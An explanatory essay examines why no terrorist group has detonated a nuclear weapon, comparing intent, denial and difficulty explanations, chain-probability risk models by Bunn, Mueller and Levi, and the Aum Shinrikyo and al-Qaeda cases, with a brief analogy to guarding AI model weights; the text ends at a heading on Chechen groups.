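# Why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, and what that implies for guarding AI model weights

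## The question, the material and the three explanations

Nuclear terrorism, in the narrow sense, is the detonation of a nuclear explosive by a group that is not a state. It has never happened. The materials needed, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, have existed since the 1940s, when the United States produced them for the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The world now has well over a thousand metric tons of them. A few groups, including the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, have tried to get a weapon or the material for one, but as far as anyone knows, none of them built a bomb.

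Experts gave that answer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities*, a backgrounder from the years after the September 2001 attacks. The committee behind the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study ordered by the US Congress, knew of no case in which terrorists had acquired a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device in the fifteen years since a federal commission warned of the danger in 2008. Osama bin Laden announced in November 2001 that he had a nuclear weapon, but US intelligence officials dismissed the claim. The word "known" still calls for some caution, because the committee put part of its evidence in a classified annex and scholars outside government have to rely on what is public.

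The absence of an attack needs explaining because experts have long thought one possible. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body to Congress, judged that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive if it had enough fissile material. Scholars still disagree about whether groups have lacked the material, the skill or the desire to build one. Those who rate the risk high are known in the literature as alarmists, and those who rate it low as skeptics.

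A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and produces no nuclear blast, while sabotage of a reactor would release radioactive material already in the plant. The United Nations definition of nuclear terrorism covers both. Neither requires a group to get bomb material or build a nuclear device, so they do little to explain why no group has set off a nuclear explosion.

### Why a group cannot make its own bomb material

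Every nuclear explosive requires bomb material, which means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Both contain atoms whose nuclei split when a neutron strikes them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

Uranium is common in rock and soil, but natural uranium can't be used in a weapon. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, revised 2024), only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that a weapon needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment, and it is hard because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically and physically, so a plant has to separate them by a slight difference in mass. Uranium counts as highly enriched once the share reaches 20 percent. Ordinary power reactors use fuel at roughly 3.5 to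 5 percent, so a thief who stole some would still need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a bomb.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. The separation is easier than enrichment because it separates one element from another. But spent fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding. The radioactivity also makes spent fuel at power stations a poor target for theft. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, notes in his lecture slides *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (2020) that plutonium makes up about 1 percent of the fuel's weight and sits inside massive, intensely radioactive assemblies.

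The scale of these plants separates states from everyone else. By Bunn's account, more than 90 percent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program, went into producing the material. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) in Washington say that producing the material was the step that kept Libya and Iraq from becoming nuclear powers, even though both governments had oil money. They think the knowledge, infrastructure and money required are very likely beyond even a well-funded terrorist group.

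That leaves stealing bomb material, buying it from someone who stole it, or receiving it from a government. (A group could also try to steal a finished weapon, which the National Academies committee regards as difficult.) All three depend on material that a state has already made. The committee concluded that a group would need a state to be complicit, to have its controls fail, or to collapse.

The Union of Concerned Scientists put the world's stock in 2024 at 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 metric tons of separated plutonium. When Bunn surveyed the stocks in 2020, they lay in hundreds of buildings and bunkers in about 22 countries, and less than a third of the total was inside weapons. Russia and the United States hold 79 percent of the weapons-usable material, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), which grades countries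 on how well they protect it. Scarcity therefore cannot explain why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon. If groups have failed for lack of material, it must be because they could not get at what exists.

### Four steps from wanting a bomb to detonating one

To carry out a nuclear attack, a terrorist group must do four things. It must want a nuclear weapon badly enough to spend people and money on one. It must acquire the weapon or the bomb material. If it has only the material, it must make a device that would explode, a stage known as weaponization. Finally, it must deliver the device to a target and set it off.

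Bunn arranges the problem in much the same way. His model begins with the number of groups that want a nuclear weapon and the chance in any year that one of them makes a serious attempt to acquire material, instead of putting the same resources into conventional attacks. The group can try the black market, an insider at a nuclear site, an outside raid or a government, and each route has its own chance of success. The next factor is the chance that the group can turn the material into a workable bomb. The last step includes the group's decision to use the bomb.

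The steps come in order, and a failure at any one of them ends the plot, so the record holds less evidence about the later steps. A group that never tries provides no evidence about how good the guards are, and one that tries but cannot find material provides none about whether its engineers could have built a bomb. Specialists argue most about weaponization, the step terrorists have had the least chance to attempt. They generally judge a uranium device simpler to make than a plutonium one, though, so the type of material a group obtained would matter.

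### Intent, denial and difficulty

Each of the three usual explanations puts the main obstacle at a different step.

The first explanation is about intent. Few groups want a nuclear weapon enough to pursue one, mostly because they have easier ways of killing people. RANE's *nuclear weapons terrorism and the nonstate actor* (2008), written by analysts at a private intelligence firm, argues that the most important lesson such groups could take from September 11 was that hijacked airliners, which are far easier to obtain than a nuclear device, can cause casualties on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise expected all but the most sophisticated terrorists to find conventional weapons more practical. Fear of retaliation may also hold some groups back, but not all of them. The National Academies committee names the Islamic State and some American extremist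 groups as actively wanting retaliation, either to start a wider war or to bring on the apocalypse they believe in, and it thinks the number of groups with a motive for nuclear or radiological attack is probably growing.

If a lack of intent explains why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, attempts to acquire one should be rare, even among groups with money, territory and technical staff. Groups that did start should have lost interest and moved on to cheaper weapons without anyone having to stop them. Even a decade of lax security should have made little difference, because hardly anyone was trying to get in.

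Under the denial explanation, groups fail at the second step because governments keep weapons and bomb material out of their reach. The National Academies committee leans this way. It found that getting enough material is the most significant barrier to an improvised device, and it said explicitly that expertise is a lesser one. The Union of Concerned Scientists agrees that lack of access to material is the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. Bunn's figure for the Manhattan Project gives this explanation some support, since a thief with stolen material would skip most of the work a state has to do. It doesn't settle the matter, because the remaining tenth of the Manhattan Project was still an enormous undertaking, and that share of a state's effort may be more than a clandestine group can manage.

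If denial explains the record, groups should have tried to build a weapon and failed to get the material. There should be buyers who found nothing genuine for sale, thieves caught by guards or police, and governments that refused to help. Attempts should also have come closer to success when controls were weak, as they were in parts of the former Soviet Union after 1991. Al-Qaeda's experience fits the first of these expectations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its agents repeatedly tried to buy highly enriched uranium in the mid-1990s and failed. But this is weaker evidence for denial than it looks, because al-Qaeda might not have been able to use the uranium even if it had bought some.

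The difficulty explanation covers the remaining steps, from weaponization to delivery. In support of it, Beyza Unal, a nuclear policy researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Is fear of nuclear terrorism distracting us from more realistic threats?* (2018) that no evidence showed terrorist groups could build a nuclear weapon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the problems a group would have to solve at the same time include finding scientists from several disciplines, obtaining specialized industrial equipment, and working safely with toxic, radioactive and explosive substances.

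The same backgrounder uses Iraq to show how hard the whole job is. Iraq tried for years, with ample funds and a dedicated research team, and failed. But Iraq is a poor example of difficulty in the strict sense, because it lacked the material. When United Nations inspectors dismantled its program in 1991, the country was probably still within three years of having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. A terrorist group with stolen uranium would have the material Iraq lacked, but not Iraq's laboratories or its freedom to work undisturbed on its own territory.

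If no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon because building one is too difficult, some group should have obtained enough material and then stalled. Investigators should have found evidence of this, such as a failed test, a workshop accident or a stock of uranium that nobody knew how to use. If this explanation is right, better guarding would have prevented little, because the thieves would have failed anyway.

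The clearest way to separate the three explanations is to consider what would happen if a capable group received enough bomb material tomorrow. Someone who credits denial should expect a real chance of a nuclear explosion within a few years. Someone who credits difficulty should expect the group to fail, perhaps after a long and expensive effort. Someone who credits intent should expect most groups to sell the material or return it for a price, with a few exceptions whose leaders had wanted a bomb all along. This experiment would be too dangerous to run, so the argument has to rely on partial evidence from each step.

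The explanations also overlap. Leaders who believe that the material is well guarded and the engineering is beyond them may never start a nuclear plot, and the historical record will then show an apparent lack of interest that is partly the result of security and technical difficulty. A shortage of attempts is therefore weaker evidence for the intent explanation than it first appears. A group's intentions could also change if the material became easier to get.

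Scholars also make the categories harder to separate. James Acton (2008), a nuclear policy researcher, discussed a colleague's half-joking graph of published opinion on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Writers who thought that terrorists could build a bomb mostly thought that they would try, although the two questions are separate. Acton guessed that terrorism experts who doubt the desire select evidence that the engineering is hard, while technical experts who find the engineering manageable tend to assume the desire. If he is right, a writer's probabilities for the different steps tend to be high together or low together, and multiplying them widens the gap between high and low estimates.

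### Model weights

AI developers also guard something against theft: their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the file on their own computers, while others publish it for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or let its provider block them. (In nuclear policy the same word refers to international checks that governments are not diverting material to weapons.) Weights resemble bomb material in that both are dangerous things their owners try to keep from thieves, but the third step is missing because someone who steals weights has no device to build. If terrorists have failed mainly because a bomb was too hard to make, decades without nuclear terrorism are poor evidence that guarding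 alone would protect weights.

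## How one chain of steps gives both high and low estimates of the risk

A chain model estimates the risk of nuclear terrorism by multiplying the chances of success at each step a group has to complete. Alarmists and skeptics have both used chain models, and they broadly agree on the steps. Yet one scholar estimates a better than one-in-four chance of an attack within ten years, while another estimates that any given attempt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

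Two Harvard scholars rate the risk high. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), Graham Allison thought an attack more likely than not within a decade if governments did no more than they were already doing. His colleague Bunn put the chance at 29 percent in a worked example. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), calls the likelihood that a terrorist group will come up with a bomb "vanishingly small". Michael Levi, who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism*, stands between them. He thinks an attack is a real possibility but objects to planning around the worst case, which makes the terrorist "ten feet tall", as the Times Higher Education review of his book, *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, puts it. Levi expects a terrorist who is short of resources and afraid of failing.

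### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2006) bases its estimate on the number of terrorist groups and the number of attempts they make. It assumes both are small, so a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than a site with enough for ten. Earlier models gave every nuclear facility a fixed chance of theft, or made the risk proportional to the amount of material in the world.

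If all the groups are alike, his model comes down to three lines:

A = N × Pa

Ps = (Po × Pos + Pi × Pis + Pb × Pbs + Pn × Pns) × Pw × Pd

Pc = 1 − (1 − Ps)^A

Here N is the number of capable groups that want a nuclear weapon, Pa is the yearly chance that one of them makes a serious acquisition attempt, and A is the expected number of attempts per year. The bracket in the second line covers the four routes: outside theft (o), insider theft (i), the black market (b) and a state (n). For each route, the first term is the share of attempts that use it and the second is the chance that such an attempt works. Pw is the chance of making a working bomb, and Pd is the chance of using it successfully. Ps is the chance that a single attempt ends in a nuclear explosion. The last line is one minus the chance that all of a year's attempts fail.

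In his numerical example, two groups each have a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in any year. That comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or about six in a decade. A fifth of the attempts are outside thefts and 20 percent of those succeed, which contributes 0.04. Insider thefts make up three in ten, with a 30 percent success rate (0.09). Black-market purchases make up another three in ten and work 20 percent of the time (0.06). The remaining fifth are requests to a state, which succeed only 5 percent of the time (0.01). The four products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five gives the group what it needs. Multiplying by 0.4 for making the bomb and 0.7 for delivering it gives 0.056. (Bunn printed 0.5 for the state's success rate in this sum, where his list of inputs has 0.05. Only 0.05 produces his answer.)

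With 0.6 attempts a year, a 5.6 percent chance per attempt becomes 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years.

Senator Richard Lugar had arrived at the same figure by polling about 85 foreign policy experts in 2004 and 2005. Their average estimate was a 29 percent chance of a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. Bunn says the match is a coincidence, and it would be a mistake to treat either number as support for the other. Lugar's question covered any nuclear explosion, including one set off by a government, although most of the experts expected terrorists to be responsible.

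Bunn offers his inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own, and some of his choices make a large difference. He counted three to six known acquisition attempts over the previous fifteen years, or 10 to 20 percent per group per year if there were two groups. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Counting only the known attempts, with everything else unchanged, lowers the ten-year chance to between 11 and 21 percent. He also showed that halving both the chances of acquisition and the chance of making a bomb would lower the ten-year chance to 8 percent.

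Bunn wanted the model mainly for comparing policies, and an arithmetic error distorts one of his comparisons. He imagined a counterterrorism campaign that removes 20 percent of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 percent, and reported that the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 9.4 percent. But he applied the 40 percent cut to the yearly risk, 0.034, instead of the chance of success per attempt, 0.056. With the error corrected, the ten-year risk falls to about 15 percent, which is roughly half the original risk instead of a third. The campaign then has no advantage over his example of better security at nuclear sites, which lowers the risk to 14 percent.

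### The same formula with two sets of inputs

In his 2020 lecture, Bunn ran the model twice, once with pessimistic assumptions and once with optimistic ones. The table shows both runs beside the earlier example, with the four routes combined into a single chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material.

| | Bunn, 2006 | Bunn, 2020, pessimistic | Bunn, 2020, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2 | 2 | 1 |
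| Chance of an attempt, per group per year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attempts expected in ten years | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt yields a weapon or material | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Chance of making a working bomb | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance of delivering and detonating it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of an explosion, per attempt | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| Chance of an explosion in ten years | 29% | 27% | 0.78% |

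Most of the optimistic inputs are a half or a third of their pessimistic counterparts, and none looks extreme on its own. But because the reductions multiply, the optimistic result is about 35 times lower than the pessimistic one.

Changing one set of inputs at a time shows which affect the estimate most. If only the number of groups and the frequency of their attempts move to the optimistic values, the ten-year chance falls from 27 percent to about 5 percent. If only the chances of making and delivering the bomb change, it falls to about 9 percent, and if only the chances of acquisition change, it falls to about 15 percent. Intent therefore accounts for the largest part of the gap, followed by difficulty and then denial. This ranking reflects how unsure Bunn was about each step, and he let the chance of acquisition vary less than the others. It does not mean that guarding material matters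 least. He considers even the optimistic result far too high a risk when a city is at stake.

### Mueller's twenty barriers and Levi's ten

Mueller uses a longer chain of twenty barriers. It describes the plot he thinks most likely, in which a group steals highly enriched uranium with insiders' help and builds its own device. The first five barriers cover getting the uranium, and the next two cover moving it across country and over a border. Eight more cover setting up a workshop, recruiting a skilled and loyal team, building the device and keeping all of this secret. The last five cover taking the device to the target and setting it off.

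He then gives the terrorists an even chance at every barrier, which he says heavily favors them. Their chance of clearing all twenty is then one in 1,048,576. He considers one chance in three per barrier somewhat more realistic, which lowers the overall chance to about one in 3.5 billion.

According to Mueller, Levi assumes only ten barriers and an 80 percent chance of getting past each, which gives about one chance in ten (0.8 to the tenth power) of getting past them all. Levi thought even these odds might persuade a group that a nuclear plot was too much of a stretch to try. But Mueller also quotes him as saying that a quantitative approach to a subject so complex and poorly understood normally becomes "intractable or meaningless".

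Levi focuses on how defenses add up. According to the Arms Control Association's review of his book, terrorists must complete every step while the defense has to succeed at only one, so several mediocre layers together can be stronger than any of them looks. At a Wilson Center event, he argued that even a small increase in the odds of failure at each stage can reduce the risk substantially. Using his numbers, if the chance of failure at each of the ten barriers rises from 20 to 30 percent, the group's overall chance of success drops from about 11 percent to about 3 percent.

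### How much the number of steps decides

The three writers' results depend heavily on how many steps they divide the plot into. The terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins, whom Mueller also cites, considered only three barriers, with even odds at each, and got a 12.5 percent chance of success. The next table gives the chance of completing a chain of three, ten or twenty steps.

| Steps | Even odds at each | 80% at each | 90% at each |
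|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.2% | 12% |

The more steps a list has, the higher the chance of success at each step should be, because each step is a smaller task. Mueller says that he could easily have listed more than twenty barriers. His fifth, for example, requires that the insiders hand over real uranium of adequate quality and that the deal is not a police sting, and he notes that he could have made it three barriers. If he had done so and kept even odds for each, his estimate would have fallen to about one in four million, even though the plot was the same. Counting the eight barriers around the workshop as one would have raised it to about one in 8,000. The even odds are therefore a claim about how hard each of these particular barriers is, rather than a neutral starting point, and Mueller defends them as such.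 He concedes that the terrorists might do better than even at a few barriers but thinks that the others more than make up for it.

Mueller also converts Bunn's inputs into odds at each barrier. By his reckoning, a 0.4 chance of making a bomb amounts to nearly 90 percent at each of the eight barriers between setting up the workshop and finishing the device, and a 0.7 chance of delivery amounts to well over 90 percent at each of the last five. He calls these numbers wildly favorable to the terrorists. Conversely, even odds at the eight workshop barriers would give a group already holding stolen uranium in a safe place about a 0.4 percent chance of finishing a bomb, a hundredth of Bunn's figure. This stage, weaponization, is the largest source of their disagreement. By comparison, even odds over the five theft barriers give about 3 percent, against the 30 percent that Bunn assumed for an insider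 plot.

### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying probabilities works even when the steps aren't independent, as long as each number is the chance of success for a group that has already passed all the earlier steps. A group that had found poorly guarded uranium, recruited insiders, kept them quiet and escaped with the material would be unusually capable, so its odds at the next barrier would probably be better than those of a typical group starting out.

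An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 99 of every 100 groups have a 50 percent chance of passing each of twenty barriers, and the other group has a 90 percent chance at each. The average chance at the first barrier is almost exactly one half, and using that average for all twenty barriers gives roughly a one in a million chance of finishing. But the capable group has a 12 percent chance of finishing, so the true chance for a group picked at random is about one in 800, more than a thousand times higher.

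Mueller anticipates the objection in part. He tried to choose barriers that were effectively independent and admits that a few are linked. He answers that even if he had overstated the odds against the terrorists a thousandfold, one in 3.5 billion would only become one in 3.5 million. The invented case shows that the error could be much larger. With his one-in-three odds for the 99 ordinary groups, the single capable group would still bring the average to about one in 800, so his estimate would be off by a factor of several million. He could reply that no such group exists, but that is a claim about actual terrorists, which the arithmetic can't settle.

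Links between steps can also hurt the terrorists. Mueller points out that a group might choose loyal members over skilled ones, which would help it stay hidden but make its bomb less likely to work. If the authorities noticed a theft quickly, every later step would be harder.

Bunn's lecture raises the same problem for the defenders. Engineers can often treat failures of a main safety system and its backup as separate accidents, but an attacker will plan to defeat both at once. If one corrupt manager can switch off the alarm and falsify the inventory, two layers of security protect little better than one. Levi's small increases in a plot's odds of failure add up as he describes only if the layers don't share a weakness.

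### Trying again

Mueller's one in a million is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while Bunn's 29 percent covers about six attempts over a decade. The number of attempts explains little of the difference. Mueller calculates that a hundred attempts, with even odds at each step, would raise the chance of at least one success to only about one in 10,000, and he considers a dozen attempts more realistic.

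Retrying a failed step could matter far more. In both men's chain models, a failure at any step ends the attempt. But a group that buys worthless material from a swindler may have lost money and time but not its people, and it can look for another seller. If a group could try each of the twenty barriers twice, a 50 percent chance per try would become a 75 percent chance per barrier, and its overall chance would rise from one in a million to about one in 300. With three tries at each, it would reach about 7 percent.

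Whether a real group gets a second chance depends on how it failed. Engineers can remake a badly machined part, but a group whose insider goes to the police is probably finished. Mueller adds that every foiled attempt exposes flaws in the defenses, which governments then repair, and that more attempts would make the groups easier to catch. The plausible effect of second tries covers a very wide range, from none to the 7 percent.

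Attempts may also be less independent of one another than Bunn's formula assumes. His 0.4 probability of making a bomb could mean that each group succeeds 40 percent of the time. It could equally mean a 40 percent chance that terrorist groups can do it at all, in which case a second group with stolen material would face the same obstacle as the first. On the second reading, his example gives about 24 percent over ten years instead of 29. This change is small next to the others, but it grows with the number of attempts, because the total could never exceed 40 percent no matter how many groups tried.

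### Probability and an opponent who adapts

Engineers developed step-by-step models of this kind, called event trees, to study the reliability of systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at measurable rates. Bunn told his students that planned human actions are not random. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may seek out the site least able to withstand an attack.

The most thorough published criticism of these estimates is *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017). Downes and Hobbs point out that an insurer can work out young drivers' accident rate from past accidents, but nuclear terrorism has no such record, so an analyst can only state a degree of belief, known as a subjective probability. Degrees of belief can be useful if the analyst has experience of similar events to calibrate them against. Downes and Hobbs argue that here there is almost none. They note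 that Bunn's estimate for black-market purchases is based on two groups, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which got any material. They therefore call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning one with too little information to support a meaningful probability, and compare it with the risk of an alien invasion.

Their second objection is that a chain model requires an analyst to state in advance how likely a group is to try the black market or approach an insider. But a group makes that choice after weighing its chances at every other step, so the analysis should produce that probability. The US National Research Council made the same criticism of official bioterrorism estimates in 2008. Fixed inputs also leave out how terrorists respond when defenses change. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings declined, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations,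 and the overall benefit was close to zero.

Bunn was aware of the problem. He wrote that adversaries might respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and that groups tend to make an attempt when they think the chances are good. He accounted for this by adjusting the inputs by hand, for example by assuming that improved security would reduce the number of attempts by 20 percent. That is reasonable, but it means that a policy's most important effect may be one the analyst assumed at the start.

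The criticism applies more to the totals than to the structure. Downes and Hobbs still see a use for chain models, because the models break a vague question into smaller ones and show where experts disagree. The comparison of Mueller and Bunn at the workshop stage is an example of such a disagreement. Downes and Hobbs would prefer to get the numbers from groups of experts rather than from individuals.

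### How far apart the estimates are, and whether it matters

Downes and Hobbs report that experts' estimates of the yearly probability run from one in three billion to more than one in two, but the two ends measure different things. The low figure is Mueller's estimate per attempt, and the high one is Allison's estimate for a whole decade. A 50 percent chance over ten years is only about 6.7 percent a year. The highest yearly estimate came from Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. According to Allison in Arts & Opinion, Garwin told Congress in 2007 that there was a 20 percent chance per year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city by any means, including terrorism. That would compound to about 89 percent over a decade. After these corrections, the estimates still differ by a factor of more than a hundred million.

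The lower end also overstates the skeptics' confidence. Mueller says only that the chances are nowhere near one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and he does not insist on one in 3.5 billion. Allison acknowledges that no established method exists for assessing the probability of such an unprecedented event and describes his own figure as a considered judgment.

Some participants think the exact number hardly matters. Jeffrey Lewis, in *More Nuclear Terrorism*, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, found it odd that Levi and Allison both dismissed the question in an online debate about how likely an attack was. Levi doubted that anyone knew the answer and said that even a small chance of catastrophe was worth worrying about. In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison likewise argues against Mueller that the difference between a 1 percent and a 20 percent likelihood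 is relatively insignificant in deciding how to respond.

That argument is sound for the range he names. Bunn put the cost of a nuclear attack at $4 trillion, so a 1 percent chance over ten years means an expected loss of $40 billion, enough to justify a great deal of spending on security. But if there were six attempts, each with Mueller's one-in-a-million chance of success, the expected loss over the decade would be about $23 million. Governments could then reasonably treat nuclear terrorism like other remote disasters, as Mueller recommends. He still supports securing the world's stocks of bomb material because it is fairly cheap.

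## Which groups sought a bomb, and why most did not

Bunn's estimate depends most on how many groups want a nuclear weapon and how often they try to get one, and history offers some evidence on both. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn et al., 2011), whose seven authors included a former CIA officer and three retired Russian officers, concluded that al-Qaeda and groups from Russia's North Caucasus had tried to acquire nuclear weapons. The only other terrorist group known to have sought them systematically was Aum Shinrikyo. There is only a hint of nuclear interest from the Islamic State, which seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014.

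### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a nuclear war between the United States and Japan would set off Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. According to RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a set of case studies for the US Air Force, he first sought power peacefully, by preaching enlightenment through yoga and meditation. After the sect did badly in Japan's 1990 general election, he began to treat Japanese and Western society as the enemy and called for violence to bring about Armageddon.

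The sect was unusually well placed to start a weapons program. It had plenty of money and recruited scientists and engineers, and Japan's legal protections for religious organizations kept the state from interfering much. According to a Japanese newspaper article reproduced in a 1995 US Senate staff report, Hideo Murai, the sect's "minister of science and technology", had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel.

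Naruto Noda, who worked under Murai, said that talk of a nuclear weapon began around the start of 1993. He recalled in the Cult Education Institute's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* that Asahara at first asked his scientists only to look into it, but was clearly serious. The sect tried to buy a weapon in Russia, which one of its leaders visited eight times in 1994. It also looked for its own uranium, which it would still have had to enrich, and in 1993 it bought a sheep station at Banjawarn in Australia. According to Eurasia Review's *Aum Shinrikyo In Pursuit Of Nuclear Weapons*, Asahara brought 25 people there with mining equipment in their luggage, and an Australian court fined two of them for carrying dangerous goods.

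RAND gives two reasons why Aum Shinrikyo failed to get a nuclear weapon. Russian officials would not sell, even though security at Russian nuclear sites was reportedly lax and Aum had high-level contacts in the government. The sect's leaders also realized how hard a bomb would be to build and put their money into chemical weapons instead. Aum released nerve gas in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

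Police then broke up much of the organization. The sect had already turned away from the nuclear project, so the arrests can't explain why it failed, though they may have prevented a second attempt. Aum's record supports denial and difficulty about equally as explanations. It also shows that even a leader who longed for nuclear war would accept another weapon when a nuclear one looked too hard.

### Al-Qaeda as a focused program

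The best evidence about al-Qaeda comes from the years just before and after the September 2001 attacks, and scholars disagree about what it means. Bunn describes a focused effort to get nuclear weapons that reported directly to Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, and carried out tests of conventional explosives in the Afghan desert. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's work after the attacks on whether al-Qaeda had weapons of mass destruction, agrees in his 2010 paper *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, which accompanies a timeline of the group's efforts.

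By Mowatt-Larssen's account, bin Laden's 1998 statement that acquiring such weapons was an Islamic duty made the search a top priority for his lieutenants. The most senior leaders managed it and kept it secret from the lower ranks, much as they did with the September 11 plot. Zawahiri also personally ran a project to develop anthrax. Mowatt-Larssen thinks it was probably meant as another way to achieve the effect of a nuclear bomb, because the leaders doubted they could get one.

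Mowatt-Larssen also notes that al-Qaeda's leaders showed little interest in dirty bombs or crude poisons, which they could have used far sooner. When a cell in Bahrain planned to release cyanide gas in the New York subway around the end of 2002, Zawahiri canceled the attack in favor of "something better". Mowatt-Larssen concludes that al-Qaeda chose weapons to suit the targets it wanted to destroy, not because the weapons were easy to obtain. If he is right, the usual assumption that terrorists will use a crude weapon before a nuclear one is wrong for this group.

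*Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Terrorism* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010) examines how the group's leaders justified nuclear weapons to other Muslims. According to the joint assessment, top al-Qaeda leaders' writings about the mass killing of civilians were in all likelihood meant to provide a formal religious basis for using them.

### Al-Qaeda as loose talk

Mueller reviews much of the same evidence and finds it weak. He argues that the story of bin Laden trying to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993 comes from a single defector, Jamal al-Fadl, who had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda and later received nearly $1 million from the US government. The man who supposedly made the purchase and a Sudanese intelligence agent both said it never happened.

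The meeting that most worries alarmists took place in Afghanistan in August 2001, when bin Laden and Zawahiri talked for two or three days with two Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majid. By the scientists' own account, which reached the press through Pakistani intelligence officers, bin Laden was intensely interested in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He said an Uzbek militant group had supplied him with radioactive material and asked how to make it into a weapon. The scientists told him he could not make one from whatever material he might have. Mahmood's son said his father told bin Laden that a bomb required a large institution and more than a few thousand rupees.

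Allison reports that US intelligence agencies concluded the two men had given al-Qaeda a blueprint for a bomb. Mueller doubts they could have. Mahmood had worked on enriching uranium and producing plutonium, not on weapon design. He had also recommended tapping spirits for free energy, and former colleagues thought him something of a madman.

American forces and journalists recovered documents from al-Qaeda's abandoned houses. The physicist David Albright studied them and found a handwritten 25-page paper entitled "Superbomb". Some sections were fairly sophisticated, but others were badly wrong, and the paper left out many critical steps. He found no sign that al-Qaeda had assembled a team of nuclear scientists or engineers. Anne Stenersen, a Norwegian terrorism researcher, learned from a captured al-Qaeda computer that the group had set aside between $2,000 and $4,000 for research on weapons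 of mass destruction, apparently all for chemical and perhaps biological work. By comparison, Aum appears to have spent $30 million on sarin alone.

Mueller also cites the diaries of a leading al-Qaeda ideologue, published in Arabic in 2005. Some members of bin Laden's circle wanted weapons of mass destruction, but the diarist complained that bin Laden had little interest and refused to pay for a project or even let planning begin. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organized the September 11 attacks, reportedly said that the group's work on an atomic bomb never went beyond searching the internet.

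Mueller finds bin Laden's public statements coy. In 1998 bin Laden told *Time* that seeking weapons to counter those of the infidels was a religious duty, but he would not say whether he had any. A statement from May of that year, which the State Department quoted as a sign of his intentions, was in context a call for Pakistan to build up a nuclear force after India's tests. Mueller thinks bin Laden's claim in November 2001 to have nuclear weapons as a deterrent was a bluff by a leader about to flee.

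### What the al-Qaeda evidence supports

The secrecy that Mowatt-Larssen describes weakens some of Mueller's evidence. If only a few senior men knew of the nuclear work, its budget might not have appeared on an ordinary office computer. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed also had reason to play the work down to his captors. But the secrecy also makes the claim of a serious program hard to check. The diaries are a bigger problem for Mowatt-Larssen, because the diarist was close to the leaders and regretted bin Laden's lack of interest.

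The explosive tests are the strongest sign that someone in al-Qaeda went beyond talking. But such tests need no bomb material, so they don't show that the group was close to having a bomb. The joint assessment also says only that the tests "reportedly" took place.

Outside experts also disagreed about whether al-Qaeda would have succeeded. Albright thought it would probably have acquired nuclear weapons if it had stayed in Afghanistan for several more years. Mueller answers that Pakistan needed 27 years to get them. That comparison is unfair to Albright in one respect, since Pakistan had to produce its own bomb material and a terrorist group might steal some. But RAND found that al-Qaeda had made little progress in designing or building a device even while the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, protected it. On the whole, the evidence suggests that some of al-Qaeda's leaders had a real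 interest in a bomb but very little ability to act on it.

Brian Jenkins, the terrorism analyst whose three-barrier estimate appeared earlier, investigated claims that al-Qaeda had already bought finished warheads. He found that writers had repeated vague rumors as proven fact. Mueller adds that al-Qaeda left no such weapon behind when it fled Afghanistan and has not used one since. Counting those rumors as acquisition attempts will put too high a number into a chain model.

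### Chechen groups

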